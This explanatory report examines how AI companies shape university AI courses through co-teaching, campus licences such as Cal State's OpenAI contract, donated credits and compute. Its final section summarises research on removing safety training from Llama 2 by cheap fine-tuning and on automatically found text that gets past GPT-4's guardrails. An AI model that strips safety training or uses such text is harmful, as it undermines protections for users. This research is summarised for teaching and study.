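# Company involvement in university AI courses and the independence of academic AI expertise

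## What does it mean for a company to co-teach a university AI course?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now help design, teach, equip and pay for university courses on the subject. Their involvement ranges from a single visiting lecture to a contract that covers every student on a campus. Industry co-teaching means that a company's staff, or staff it pays, help design or teach a university course, or that the company supplies the course's content. The practice matters outside the classroom because governments and journalists often ask university researchers to judge AI companies' claims about their products, and a company that teaches AI courses is helping to train some of the people who will later make those judgments.

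### An invented course, and where a company can enter it

Suppose a large public university offers a course called Building and Testing Language Models. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Sixty students take the fourteen-week course. They train a small model of their own and, in the last month, test a commercial one for unreliable or dangerous behaviour. The department could run the course without a company's help, but a company could become involved at seven points, and the department might have sensible reasons to welcome it at each.

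A company can help shape a course's syllabus by giving the department ready-made lectures and exercises, or by having its managers sit on the body that proposes the course. At Michigan State University, a council of administrators and business leaders recommended an AI elective in January 2026, and the faculty senate objected that the council's proposals bypassed the university's own procedures (The State News, *MSU and business leaders recommend new AI-centered courses amid faculty dissent*, 2026).

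A company can also be involved more directly by paying part of the lecturer's salary. In a dual appointment, one person holds a university post and a company job at the same time. For example, a professor might work three days a week for the university and two for an AI company. Boaz Barak, who taught Harvard's first AI safety course in autumn 2025, described such a split between Harvard and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025).

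Professors may also invite guest speakers they know from industry. Barak wrote that he found it easier to get speakers from OpenAI than from elsewhere. Stanford's autumn 2025 course on safe AI had two guests from OpenAI, who lectured on AI and mental health, as well as guests from universities. A company speaker can influence a course through the choice of topic, even without advertising anything.

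Companies supply software to universities in several ways. A campus licence gives a whole university access to one company's AI product. LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the University of California's $1.2 million agreement for ChatGPT Edu covers all students and faculty, and that some faculty called it unwise. Companies also give tools directly to students. CSU Bakersfield, a campus of California State University, advertises a free year of an AI coding environment called Kiro for class projects and final-year work. API credits are prepaid use of a company's model through its application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send requests to the model over the internet. If a company donates $100 of credits to each student in the invented course, the model they test in the last month will most likely be the donor's.

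The professor could instead choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Students can then inspect and change the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training that determine its output, whereas through an API they send text and get text back. But somebody has to find machines to run the model on.

Those machines provide compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The website of Stanford's spring 2026 course on building language models thanks a cloud company, Modal, for sponsoring its compute, and lists public prices of $4.99 to $7.49 an hour for a single high-end chip, with Modal's at $6.25. If each of the sixty invented students needs twenty hours, the bill at Modal's price is $7,500. That is a minor expense for most companies, but a noticeable one for a department with no budget for it.

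A company can also offer a prize for the best final project, and whoever sets the theme has some influence over what students build. According to the California State University system's *AI Timeline*, IBM and CSU ran a hackathon for about 160 students in March 2026, in which teams worked on health care, semiconductor manufacturing and education.

Companies can shape a course through hiring, even without a contract with the university. Students who hope to work for an AI company pick projects that its recruiters will recognise, and a department that wants its graduates to find work pays attention to what employers ask for. CodePath, a nonprofit whose instructor co-teaches the introductory AI course at Howard University, designs its teaching around employers' needs, Government Technology reported. Students can also meet possible employers in the course itself. In a programme that CSU Bakersfield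 announced for autumn 2026, students will work with OpenAI engineers on local community projects, according to the television station KERO.

Under the definition above, a company co-teaches a course when it writes lectures, pays a teacher's salary or sends a guest speaker. Providing licences, donated credits, sponsored chips, prizes or recruiters does not strictly count, because nobody from the company teaches or writes the content. These contributions are still relevant because they affect which exercises a teacher can afford to set and which ones students want to do.

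### Alignment, safety norms and conflicts of interest

The last month of the invented course is about safety, and two terms from that subject need care. Alignment is work on making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. Researchers also use the word for the result of that work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence written for governments, defines alignment in its glossary as a system's propensity to act in line with human intentions, values or norms. It adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. When the teacher works for a developer, it matters a good deal whose intentions the lectures assume.

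A safety norm is a shared view of which AI risks matter, what counts as evidence about them, and what a developer ought to do. One example is the view that a developer should test a new model for dangerous abilities before release, and that finding none is enough to justify selling it. Students can pick up such a norm from the choice of readings and from which questions the lecturer treats as settled, even if no one argues for it.

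The professor with two employers has a conflict of interest. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written about medicine by a US National Academies committee in 2009, defines this as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. In the invented course, the primary interest is the students' education, and the secondary interests are the professor's company pay and her wish to advance at the company. The committee said explicitly that a conflict exists whether or not it sways anyone, so saying that she has one is not an accusation. Barak called his own position a potential conflict of interest. By the committee's definition, he had a conflict as soon as he held both posts, and only its effect on his teaching was uncertain. He wrote that he was trying to bring in a diversity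 of speakers and was not yet sure how well he was managing.

The committee considered the objection that people could ignore a lecturer's salary and judge the lectures instead. It answered that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motives, and that trying to would be intrusive. Most people who rely on a professional's judgement also cannot assess it themselves. Students, for example, enrol because they do not yet know the subject. The committee cited research suggesting that small gifts may influence decisions, sometimes without the recipient noticing, so the concern applies to free software as well as salaries. It treated conflict of commitment, where a professor with two jobs may neglect one of them, as a separate problem of time.

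### The independent check and its four jobs

People outside an AI company provide an independent check on it when they can test its claims, publish the results and advise the public without its permission. Nonprofit evaluators and government institutes do some of this work, but universities are especially well placed to do it, and some of their leaders say so. Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, founding dean of the new computing and AI college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, called the university "a perfect place" for a counterbalance to industry, according to WisBusiness' *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry* (2026). In the same talk he welcomed the chance to build new companies, which suggests how many roles universities now try to fill. The independent check consists of four tasks.

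The most familiar use of independent AI expertise is testing what companies claim. If a company announces that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, an outside tester tries to make it do so and reports what happened. The tester needs access to the model, enough time, and freedom to publish, and at present the companies largely decide all of these. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to set up outside evaluators, cites reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very short turnaround times. It concludes that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Other claims can be tested too. *AI threatens universities' ability to bolster democracy*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, urges academics to compare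 AI firms' marketing promises with the empirical evidence.

Another job for academic experts is to set research questions that companies neglect. A developer has more reason to study whether its next model is fit for release than how its last one affected hospital patients or loan applicants. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. Company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, while attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined. The paper also reports significant gaps in research on AI in health care and finance, persuasive and addictive features, and copyright. A count of papers cannot show why companies chose their topics, and it misses their unpublished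 research, but these gaps are a reasonable place for outside researchers to start.

Governments need advice from people who do not depend on the companies they may regulate. The *International AI Safety Report* is the largest example. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 contributing experts. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content. Most advice is on a smaller scale, such as a professor sitting on a regulatory committee or pointing out that a draft rule will not work.

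A university course's direct job is to train people who can do the other three, so questions about teaching are also questions about independence. A university might publish excellent critical research this year and still lose its ability to act as a check in fifteen years, if its graduates have neither the skills nor the inclination to carry on. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) found it very problematic that people generally believe "the AI labs have the best scientists" and so must know what they are talking about. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that scholars may go from directing research to being skilled users of proprietary tools.

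### Why AI differs from most sciences

In most sciences, outsiders can get access to what they want to study. A climate scientist can measure carbon dioxide without asking an oil company. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that research on digital technology lacks this access, because the industry produces and controls the data needed to decide whether to regulate it. They compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies could see how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had legal grounds to keep the records private. Technology companies are also a major funder of the field.

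Most of their cases come from social media, above all from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In one large project with academics, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and the project's independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission". Whether AI will follow the same course is partly a matter of inference, but the companies' control over the essentials is easy to document.

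Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Most of the rest were joint projects. For 80 of the 95, the developers released no training code, which limits outsiders' ability to reproduce results or check safety claims. The most common form of release was through an API, which lets the company monitor traffic and change or withdraw the model. These figures come from a hand-picked list that favours state-of-the-art models, which are expensive. Universities would have a larger share of a list of every model ever trained.

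Companies hold both the data used to train a model and the records of what millions of people ask it and what it answers. The conversation records matter more for many safety questions, but a university that downloads an open-weight model does not get them.

According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia chips account for more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Skilled people have also moved to industry. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* summarises a 2023 article in which Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that industry increasingly dominated computing power, large datasets and highly skilled researchers. They warned that public-interest alternatives to important AI tools might become scarce.

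Medicine is similar in some ways. Drug companies make the drugs, pay for many of the trials and hold much of the data. But a hospital can buy a drug and run its own trial, and over decades journals and regulators have built safeguards such as public trial registers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that journals publishing technology research do not typically require registration, even for experiments on users' health and well-being.

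Some developments help to offset academics' dependence on AI companies. Governments have begun to pay for shared computing power that academics can use, including a pilot programme in the United States, the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Britain and several European supercomputers. Open-weight models also let university labs do things that no API allows.

### Two rival claims

Supporters of company teaching claim that it keeps courses current and spreads knowledge of AI safety. They argue that companies have the leading models, the data and many of the best researchers, and therefore much of the practical knowledge, so a department that keeps company staff out will teach outdated methods. Howard redesigned its introductory course around AI-assisted programming because entry-level jobs now require it. Barak could draw on close knowledge of OpenAI's model spec, the company's document on how its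 models should behave, and had his students write specifications of their own. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, his head teaching assistant called the course a good thing that more universities should do, though as someone who helped run it, the assistant was not an independent observer. Support from critics of company involvement is stronger evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not want companies and universities kept apart, since collaboration can give academics data they would otherwise never see and can carry academic ideas into real products.

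The rival claim is that company teaching narrows what students learn and weakens the independent check. Chris Wegemer of the University of California, Los Angeles, makes a version of this claim in *Why higher ed’s AI rush could put corporate interests over public service*, an essay on the partnerships universities have signed. In the invented course, students might learn one company's tools and mistake its safety norms for the field's. The professor might leave out a lawsuit against her other employer because the week is already full. The department, which needs sponsored chips again next year, might not encourage a student who wants to publish the donor's worst test results. None of these people would have lied. A company may not even need to influence anyone, since it can shift a field by funding researchers whose methods already suit it.

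Company involvement could narrow what students learn without weakening academia's check on AI companies, or the reverse. Narrowing would show up in syllabuses and in what students can do at the end of term. A weaker check would show up years later, in who tests the models, who publishes unwelcome results and whom governments can call on. Students might also leave a company-taught course knowing more about current safety methods than any textbook could have taught them, but less inclined than other students to ask whether those methods are enough.

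How much students lose when the company leaves also depends on who would otherwise teach them. They lose a lot if the alternative is a professor who has never had access to a leading model, and much less if it is a professor with open-weight models and publicly funded compute.

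## Which companies teach in universities, and on what terms?

AI companies supply universities with a lot of software but little teaching, and the two raise different questions about independence. Suppose a student uses Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to debug a program for an assignment her professor wrote. She is learning with a company's product. If Anthropic helped write the assignment, she is also learning from the company, which has a commercial interest in what students come to regard as good use of its product. Barak's safety course at Harvard, taught by an OpenAI employee, is a clear case of teaching by an AI company, but most arrangements are less clear-cut.

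Nobody seems to have counted the university AI courses that companies help to write or teach. Outsiders learn about them from press releases, student newspapers and public-records requests, so the known cases are probably unrepresentative. Companies and universities announce the deals they are proud of. Journalists can often obtain a public university's contract, but rarely a private one's. A guest lecture or a few hundred dollars of API credits may leave no public trace. The known cases therefore show what kinds of terms exist, but not how common each is.

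### Courses that companies help to write

Anthropic's AI Fluency courses come closest to being company-written material that any university can teach. Anthropic (2025) added three of them to an earlier introductory course: one for students, one for academics who want to use AI in their teaching, and one for academics who want to teach AI fluency. It developed them with professors Rick Dakan of Ringling College of Art and Design and Joseph Feller of University College Cork in Ireland.

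The course on teaching AI fluency has unusually open terms. Dakan and Feller (2025) share its copyright with Anthropic, and Ireland's Higher Education Authority, a public body, helped fund it. The licence lets anyone copy and adapt the course for non-commercial purposes if they credit its makers and share their version on the same terms. The examples use Claude, but any chatbot will work, according to the course sheet. A lecturer could remove Claude or add a class on the lawsuits against Anthropic without asking permission. Universities can use the course without paying or signing a contract that either side could end.

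An open licence does not remove a course's assumptions, though. The student version teaches responsible collaboration with AI and has students write a personal commitment to responsible use, which seems to leave little room for asking whether to use a chatbot for coursework at all. Lecturers can add that question, but those short of time will probably teach the course with few changes.

Anthropic launched a Higher Education Advisory Board on the same day. Its chair is Rick Levin, who was president of Yale for twenty years and later ran Coursera, an online course company. Other members include James DeVaney of the University of Michigan, Julie Schell of the University of Texas at Austin and Matthew Rascoff, Stanford's vice provost for digital education. The board advises Anthropic, but these three hold senior posts in teaching technology, so their universities might well want their opinion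 when choosing an AI supplier. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it pays the members. Under the National Academies committee's definition, a paid seat would give a member a conflict of interest whenever the university considered buying Claude. At Michigan State, by contrast, business leaders advised the university.

Howard University redesigned its introductory AI course with the nonprofit CodePath and the Thurgood Marshall College Fund, and students use Anthropic's Claude for the AI-assisted programming. According to Anthropic, this is the first time a university has given academic credit for CodePath's applied AI curriculum. Anthropic also has its own partnership with CodePath, which is putting Claude and its programming tool, Claude Code, at the centre of courses for more than 20,000 students. Anthropic can therefore influence what Howard's students learn through the supplier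 of their curriculum, without employing their instructor. In its announcement, Anthropic does not give any sums or an end date, or say whether Howard's faculty voted on the course.

The main argument for the partnership is access. More than 40 per cent of CodePath's students come from families earning under $50,000 a year, and many attend community colleges or state universities that could not easily buy such tools for them. In autumn 2025 more than 100 students tried Claude Code on real open-source projects, and those Anthropic consulted called the experience valuable and challenging. CodePath's chief executive, Michael Ellison, claims that CodePath can now teach in two years what used to take four, but the announcement gives no data to support this. Anthropic and CodePath plan to publish research together on how AI is changing coding education. That research could test Ellison's claim,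 but they are the two organisations with the most to gain from a good result.

The University of Waterloo in Canada seems to have kept more control over the design. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to businesses, is supporting the university's new certificate in "AI Transformation and Change Management" (University of Waterloo, *Cohere and UWaterloo team up to lead AI transformation in the workplace*, 2026). One of the university's own institutes led the development, and the first students start in January 2027, with 20 work placements reserved for them (University of Waterloo, *Partnering to lead AI transformation across organizations*). Cohere (2026) calls the curriculum "technology-inclusive" and promises that students will study a workplace's problems before deciding where AI can help, which is a sensible order. Still, the certificate trains people to bring AI into organisations,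 which are Cohere's customers, and a company might be less willing to support a course that taught people to advise employers against bad AI purchases.

### A gift of credits in Australia

Some companies pay for the tools used in courses but do not write or teach the courses. In April 2026 the Australian National University (ANU) announced that Anthropic had donated A$500,000, which computing courses will use as credits for Claude. Student project teams were already working with Claude and Claude Code. A large first-year course, a new one on building web prototypes quickly and at least one more advanced course were due to follow later in the year. ANU staff write and teach all of these.

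Alex Potanin, who leads the school's use of generative AI with students, defended the gift as fair because it gives every student the same tools, whatever their finances. This is a good argument, since without a gift or a licence some students buy a subscription and the rest make do without one. But the gift also steers these courses towards Claude, even if nobody at Anthropic looks at the syllabus.

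The school expects more courses to join over the next couple of years. When the A$500,000 runs out, ANU will have to pay, find another donor or rewrite its exercises. The university did not announce a plan for that or mention a faculty vote. In the same announcement, it welcomed an agreement between the Australian government and Anthropic to cooperate on AI safety research. If the government later wants a second opinion on Anthropic's models, ANU would be an obvious place to ask, but its computing school would have to declare Anthropic's donation.

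### Campus licences

The university is usually the customer under a campus licence. Professors decide whether and how to use the software in class, and the company doesn't write the courses. Disputes about licences have therefore been about who made the decision and what the university agreed to.

Dartmouth College announced a partnership with Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Its professors still have much say in how they use AI in their teaching. According to The Dartmouth's *College announces AI partnership with Anthropic* (2026), the government professor Sean Westwood has students learn to use Claude as a programming assistant for political analysis. The computer scientist Sarah Preum has her students solve a problem themselves, then by prompting a language model, and compare the results. Westwood's students learn a tool they may well need at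 work, but Preum's exercise, which compares a model's performance with the students' own code, is closer to the testing that an independent expert does.

When professors complained, a Dartmouth spokeswoman pointed out that the provost had told a general faculty meeting about the deal three weeks before the public announcement. Mary Coffey, an art historian, said members of the faculty group on AI had told her that administrators consulted them only after deciding, and that the group merely helped shape the message. The group's members did not respond to the newspaper. Matthew Garcia, another professor, objected that administrators had not been open about the terms. He wanted the college to be transparent about its dealings with companies, but not to avoid them altogether.

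Coffey and Garcia had another reason to be unhappy, as they were among more than 130 arts and sciences professors whose publications appeared in a class-action lawsuit over Anthropic's use of copyrighted work to train Claude. Anthropic settled the suit for $1.5 billion. In a survey of faculty the previous May, though, about 60 per cent of respondents thought it important for students to learn to use generative AI effectively within five years. That does not mean they supported a contract with Anthropic, and Dartmouth does not seem to have held a vote on one.

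Praveen Kopalle, a marketing professor at Dartmouth's business school, suggested that the partnership could help Anthropic stand out from its competitors, which he thought it needed to do, and give it real data from education to improve its product. It is not public whether the contract lets Anthropic use data in that way.

The University of Chicago bought or received an even broader licence on equally unclear terms. Its president announced in 2026 that all students, faculty and staff would get Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations. He set up two faculty committees on AI at the same time, so they could advise on how to use the licence but not on whether to have it. Instructors may still ban AI from their own courses. The Chicago Maroon, the student newspaper, asked how long the deal would last, what the usage limits were and whether the university would monitor chats, and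 got no immediate answer.

Chicago also has an older link with Anthropic that is more directly relevant to independent expertise. Since July 2025, all faculty economists at its Becker Friedman Institute have had access to Claude Enterprise as part of a joint project with the company to study how AI affects the economy and jobs. Governments are likely to want economists' advice on that subject.

The University of Toronto is trying to keep control of its own AI system while using companies' products within it. Under a multi-year partnership announced in July 2026, Cohere's software will work inside the university's own AI platform and help people carry out tasks across the university's systems (Cohere, 2026). The University of Toronto's *Welcome to the AI Kitchen* also lists a gateway, built in-house and not yet available, that will connect the university's developers to several leading models.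 If this works, Toronto should be able to replace one supplier without retraining everybody. Cohere's announcement did not include a price or the terms on which either side could end the deal.

The University of California (UC) has had a systemwide agreement with OpenAI since June 2024, under which individual campuses bought ChatGPT. A new deal that covers everyone starts in December and costs $1.2 million a year, according to the Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). In The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026), some professors warn that the deal could look like an endorsement of AI use in all courses. Instructors can still set their own rules, but students who get an account from the university may reasonably assume that the university wants them to use it.

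### California State University and OpenAI

OpenAI's largest contract with any higher education institution is with the California State University system, according to EdSource, a California education news organisation. Public-records requests have also made it the best documented. OpenAI and Cal State signed the *OpenAI Services Agreement* in January 2025, and Cal State's chancellor announced it the next month. Cal State paid about $17 million for 18 months without inviting competing bids. In 2026 it renewed for three years at $13 million a year.

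The price per user fell steeply as the number of users rose. Cal State paid far less per user than UC Davis did under the older University of California arrangements, according to UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*.

| Buyer and period | Users | Total price | Price per user per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal State, January to June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million | $96 |
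| Cal State, July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $30 |
| Cal State, three years from July 2026 | 675,000 | $13 million a year | about $19 |
| UC Davis, earlier contract | individual accounts | | $240 |
| UC Davis, later contract | individual accounts | | $144 |

These prices are per licence, and many licences went unused. By September 2025 people had activated just over 140,000 Cal State accounts, according to The Orion, the student newspaper at Cal State's Chico campus. If nobody else had signed up, Cal State would have been paying about $107 a year for each activated account. The cheap licences also seem to have been for a lesser version, because Cal State could upgrade chosen users to what the order form calls the "standard ChatGPT Edu offering" for another $5.50 a month. UC's new deal costs less than a tenth as much as Cal State's renewal, although UC, the smaller system,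 is far more than a tenth of Cal State's size.

OpenAI agreed not to train its models on what Cal State's users type or the answers they receive, and not to use Cal State's name or logo in marketing without written consent. Either side could end the original contract if the other went bankrupt or committed a serious breach and did not fix it within thirty days. Cal State could also leave in a few other cases, such as if the state legislature withheld the money, but it could not cancel at will. LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT* reported that under the renewal, Cal State can cancel each year with advance notice. The renewal also lets students keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate, which helps those looking for work and gives OpenAI a year to turn them into paying customers.

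Cal State chose OpenAI without competitive bids. NPR obtained two internal documents, which it describes in *This big university system is embracing AI*. In the first, from December 2024, university leaders called a possible partnership a "huge branding" opportunity. The second, from 2025, advised officials to answer questions about the missing bids by calling the deal "essential for the success of the CSU's AI strategy". Ed Clark, the system's chief information officer, told NPR that OpenAI had made the most cost-effective offer and that the first document showed how thoughtfully Cal State had made its choice. The low price per user supports his claim about cost, but without bids nobody knows what a rival would have charged for the same half a million accounts.

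The 2025 announcement surprised many of the product's intended users. Katie Karroum, an officer of Cal State's student association, had expected the chancellor's office to consult the association first, according to KPBS's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026). By the time of the renewal, Cal State had a generative AI advisory committee of students, faculty and staff, which unanimously recommended keeping the contract. The faculty do not seem to have voted on either the original deal or the renewal.

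### The petition, the survey and the supporters

Two San Francisco State professors, Martha Kenney and Martha Lincoln, are the contacts for *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, an Action Network petition against renewing Cal State's ChatGPT Edu contract. By March 2026, more than 3,000 people had backed it, including over 1,600 Cal State faculty, students and alumni (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI*). The petitioners mainly object that ChatGPT Edu is a general chatbot, "not designed, trained, or optimized for education", and that it is identical to the free version apart from its privacy and security features. The last claim is overstated, since NPR reported that ChatGPT Edu has features the free version lacks.

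They also wanted Cal State to spend the money on staff. Sonoma State University, one of its campuses, laid off 46 faculty members and closed six departments in January 2025, and San Francisco State had lost 615 lecturer posts in two years. The money for one year of the renewed contract would have covered about 9 per cent of Cal State's $144 million budget cut that year, and could have saved many lecturers' jobs.

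Lincoln also told EdSource that some people suspect ChatGPT of being very dangerous to a small share of its users, and that Cal State implies it is "fine and safe to use" by giving it to everyone. Plaintiffs in California lawsuits claim that ChatGPT use has led to suicide or psychological harm. On Lincoln's argument, a university can teach students that a product is safe just by distributing it.

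The professors who support the contract answer that students will use chatbots whatever the university does. Nik Janos and Zach Justus of Chico State argued that without ChatGPT Edu some students would use the free version, which is more limited and protects personal data less well. Justus told NPR that leaving students to buy their own subscriptions would systematically favour the richer ones. Taiyo Inoue, a mathematician at the Maritime Academy, thought that faculty should take part and help shape the technology because of its risks, including false answers and harm to mental health, since they could do little about them from outside.

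More than 94,000 students and employees answered a Cal State survey on AI in autumn 2025, and both sides can cite its results. About 64 per cent of students said AI had helped their learning, but roughly 65 per cent were sceptical that it was benefiting education overall. Among faculty, 56 per cent reported a positive effect on their work and, on a separate question, 52 per cent reported a negative one. Clark cited the positive answers as evidence that the petition did not represent the community. But the survey had no question about whether people agreed with the contract, and it covers only those who chose to respond.

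The usage figures support the supporters' case less well. About 84 per cent of students used ChatGPT, but only about a quarter of those, or roughly one in five of all respondents, used the version that Cal State pays for. The vast majority reported using the free version. If Cal State bought ChatGPT Edu for fairness and data security, the contract did not help with most student use. The figures do not help the petitioners much either, because they suggest that most students would have kept using ChatGPT if the contract had been cancelled.

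Neither side thinks the renewal settled the dispute. Zinshteyn (2026) reported in *Cal State faculty push to prevent AI tools from replacing them* that a union-backed bill to stop Cal State replacing faculty with generative AI was close to clearing the state legislature in June 2026, although there were few examples of such replacement. Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that students at San Diego State protested against the contract in October.

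### What the contract means for teaching

OpenAI sold Cal State accounts but no courses, and professors are leading the 63 projects in which the system is trying out AI in subjects from Japanese to computer science. Many have had little help. Some told Mills Rodrigo that the workshops on offer covered AI in general rather than how to teach with it. Only 0.7 per cent of students and 16 per cent of faculty had completed voluntary training, according to *Cal State Struck a Surprise Deal with OpenAI*, Ground News' summary of reporting by the news organisation CalMatters.

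Cal State's wider plans bring companies into teaching. Planning documents obtained through a records request describe AI training sessions and apprenticeships at technology companies that would create a "pipeline of AI-skilled graduates". The system's partners include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, but Cal State has disclosed a major financial arrangement only with OpenAI. The Bakersfield programme that pairs students with OpenAI engineers fits the same plan.

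The contract could also limit what a professor teaches, even though OpenAI has no say in the syllabus. Cal State agreed in 2025 that its users would not bypass the product's "protective measures or safety mitigations", reverse-engineer it or use its answers to build competing models. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons for such terms. But in the last month of the invented course, students try to make a commercial model behave dangerously, and under Cal State's licence many of the obvious exercises would break the rule against bypassing protections. OpenAI could give a class permission, and the students could then test the product only for as long as the company allowed it.

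## Does access to computing power and models decide which AI methods students learn?

Cal State's ban on bypassing ChatGPT's protections applies to people who use ChatGPT through the university's licence. A class that downloads an open-weight model can attack it without asking OpenAI, but it needs chips to run the model and someone to maintain them. What students learn to do with a model therefore depends partly on the kind of access their department can get, and companies give away some kinds of access much more readily than others.

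### Four kinds of access

Most students start by prompting a closed model, one whose parameters the developer keeps private. A student can write 200 questions about medicines, send each one ten times through the API, and count how often the model gives dangerous advice. She can also change a patient's sex or age and see whether the advice changes, but she can observe only the model's inputs and outputs.

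Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. With an open-weight model, students choose the examples, run the training for a few hours and compare the model's answers before and after. Lukas Berglund and colleagues used this kind of experiment to show that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A. They had support from a computing cluster that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs for researchers outside industry. Some companies have also sold fine-tuning of their closed models. The customer uploads examples and can use the altered model, but the company runs the training and keeps the parameters.

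To train a model from scratch, which is also called pre-training, students collect and clean text, split it into tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and build a network whose parameters start out random. They then repeatedly adjust the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The resulting model will be weak, but students control everything that went into it, so they can train two models that differ only in their data and attribute any difference in behaviour to the data.

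Students can also inspect a model's internals if they have its parameters, which requires an open-weight model or one they trained themselves. As a model processes a sentence, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. Students can record these and look for a pattern that appears when, for example, the sentence is false. The pattern might accompany the model's answer without causing it, so a careful student then alters the activations and checks whether the answer changes.

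### What $10,000 buys for sixty students

Suppose the department gives the hypothetical course $10,000 for all of this, or about $167 a student. That would buy 1,600 hours on one high-end chip at $6.25 an hour, the Modal price that Stanford listed in late March 2026.

| Exercise | Assumed use | Cost for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a closed model | 2,000 exchanges per student, 1,000 tokens each, at $10 per million tokens | $1,200 |
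| Inspecting a small open-weight model | One chip for 10 hours per student | $3,750 |
| Fine-tuning an open-weight model | 20 teams, each with four chips for 10 hours | $5,000 |
| Training a tiny model from scratch | One chip for 20 hours per student | $7,500 |
| Training a model with 160 million parameters | 20 teams, each with one chip for 7 days | $21,000 |
| Training a model with 1 billion parameters | One model for the whole class, on four chips for 8 days | $4,800 |

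The token price is a round number for illustration, since API prices vary widely between models, and the hours for the smaller exercises are rough guesses. The figure of four chips per fine-tuning team comes from *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a workshop report for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which gives four to eight Nvidia H100 chips as a typical requirement for fine-tuning or running an existing large model. The times in the last two rows are estimates for H100s from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). The chip price is for the newer B200, which should finish sooner, so those two costs are probably too high.

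Prompting, inspecting and fine-tuning together cost $9,950, which uses up the budget. If every student also trains a tiny model, the total is $17,450. If three students shared each model, that exercise would cost only $2,500, but the course would still be over budget.

If an AI company donates $100 of API credits to each student, the gift has a face value of $6,000 but saves the department only $1,200. Credits for a closed model cover only the prompting exercise in the table, which the department could most easily have afforded itself. Credits are worth more in a course where students set AI agents to work on software for hours, because an agent can use millions of tokens on one project. A company that rents out chips by the hour could help with everything in the table except the prompting.

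### What a student with only an API cannot find out

When a commercial chatbot refuses a dangerous request, a student using the API cannot tell whether the model learned to refuse or the company put a separate filter in front of it. If most of the safety is in the filter, anyone who steals the model's parameters gets a dangerous model. The company knows which it is, but the student has to rely on what the company says.

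She also cannot test how well a model's safety training survives further training by someone who has the parameters. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues, whom CAIS also lists among its cluster's users, spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and cut the rate at which it refused harmful instructions to below 1 per cent. The invented course spends about $250 on each fine-tuning team, so its students could try something similar, although a professor might reasonably want them only to measure the change and then delete the modified model.

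Finding out where a model's behaviour came from is harder still. If a model does well on a published safety test, it may have learned to behave safely, or the test and its answers may have been in its training data. Students cannot tell which through an API, and open weights are not enough either, because most developers who release them do not publish the training data. To find out, students need a model whose developer has published the data, or one they trained from scratch.

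Outside researchers have found ways around some of these limits. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues built a lie detector that needs no access to a model's internals. It works by putting a fixed set of unrelated questions to the model after a suspected lie and using the answers to predict whether the model lied. Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to search automatically for text that defeats safety training, and found that the same text could get past the guardrails on GPT-4, a closed model from OpenAI. They needed open weights to run the search, and API access to find out that the text worked on a product millions of people used.

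Access to open-weight models is no substitute for an API. Someone who wants to know whether a company's chatbot gives safe medical advice has to test that chatbot, including its filters. A course that never used a commercial product would leave its students unable to check most of the claims that companies make to the public.

### How much compute academics have had

Universities once built many of the largest AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Among those in the top quarter for compute compared with others of their time, the share made by academic laboratories fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

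Academics responded partly by studying what companies released. After Google published the language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that such releases can steer researchers towards topics that interest the company. They also attribute part of the compute divide between companies and universities to academic research being more varied and often not needing much compute.

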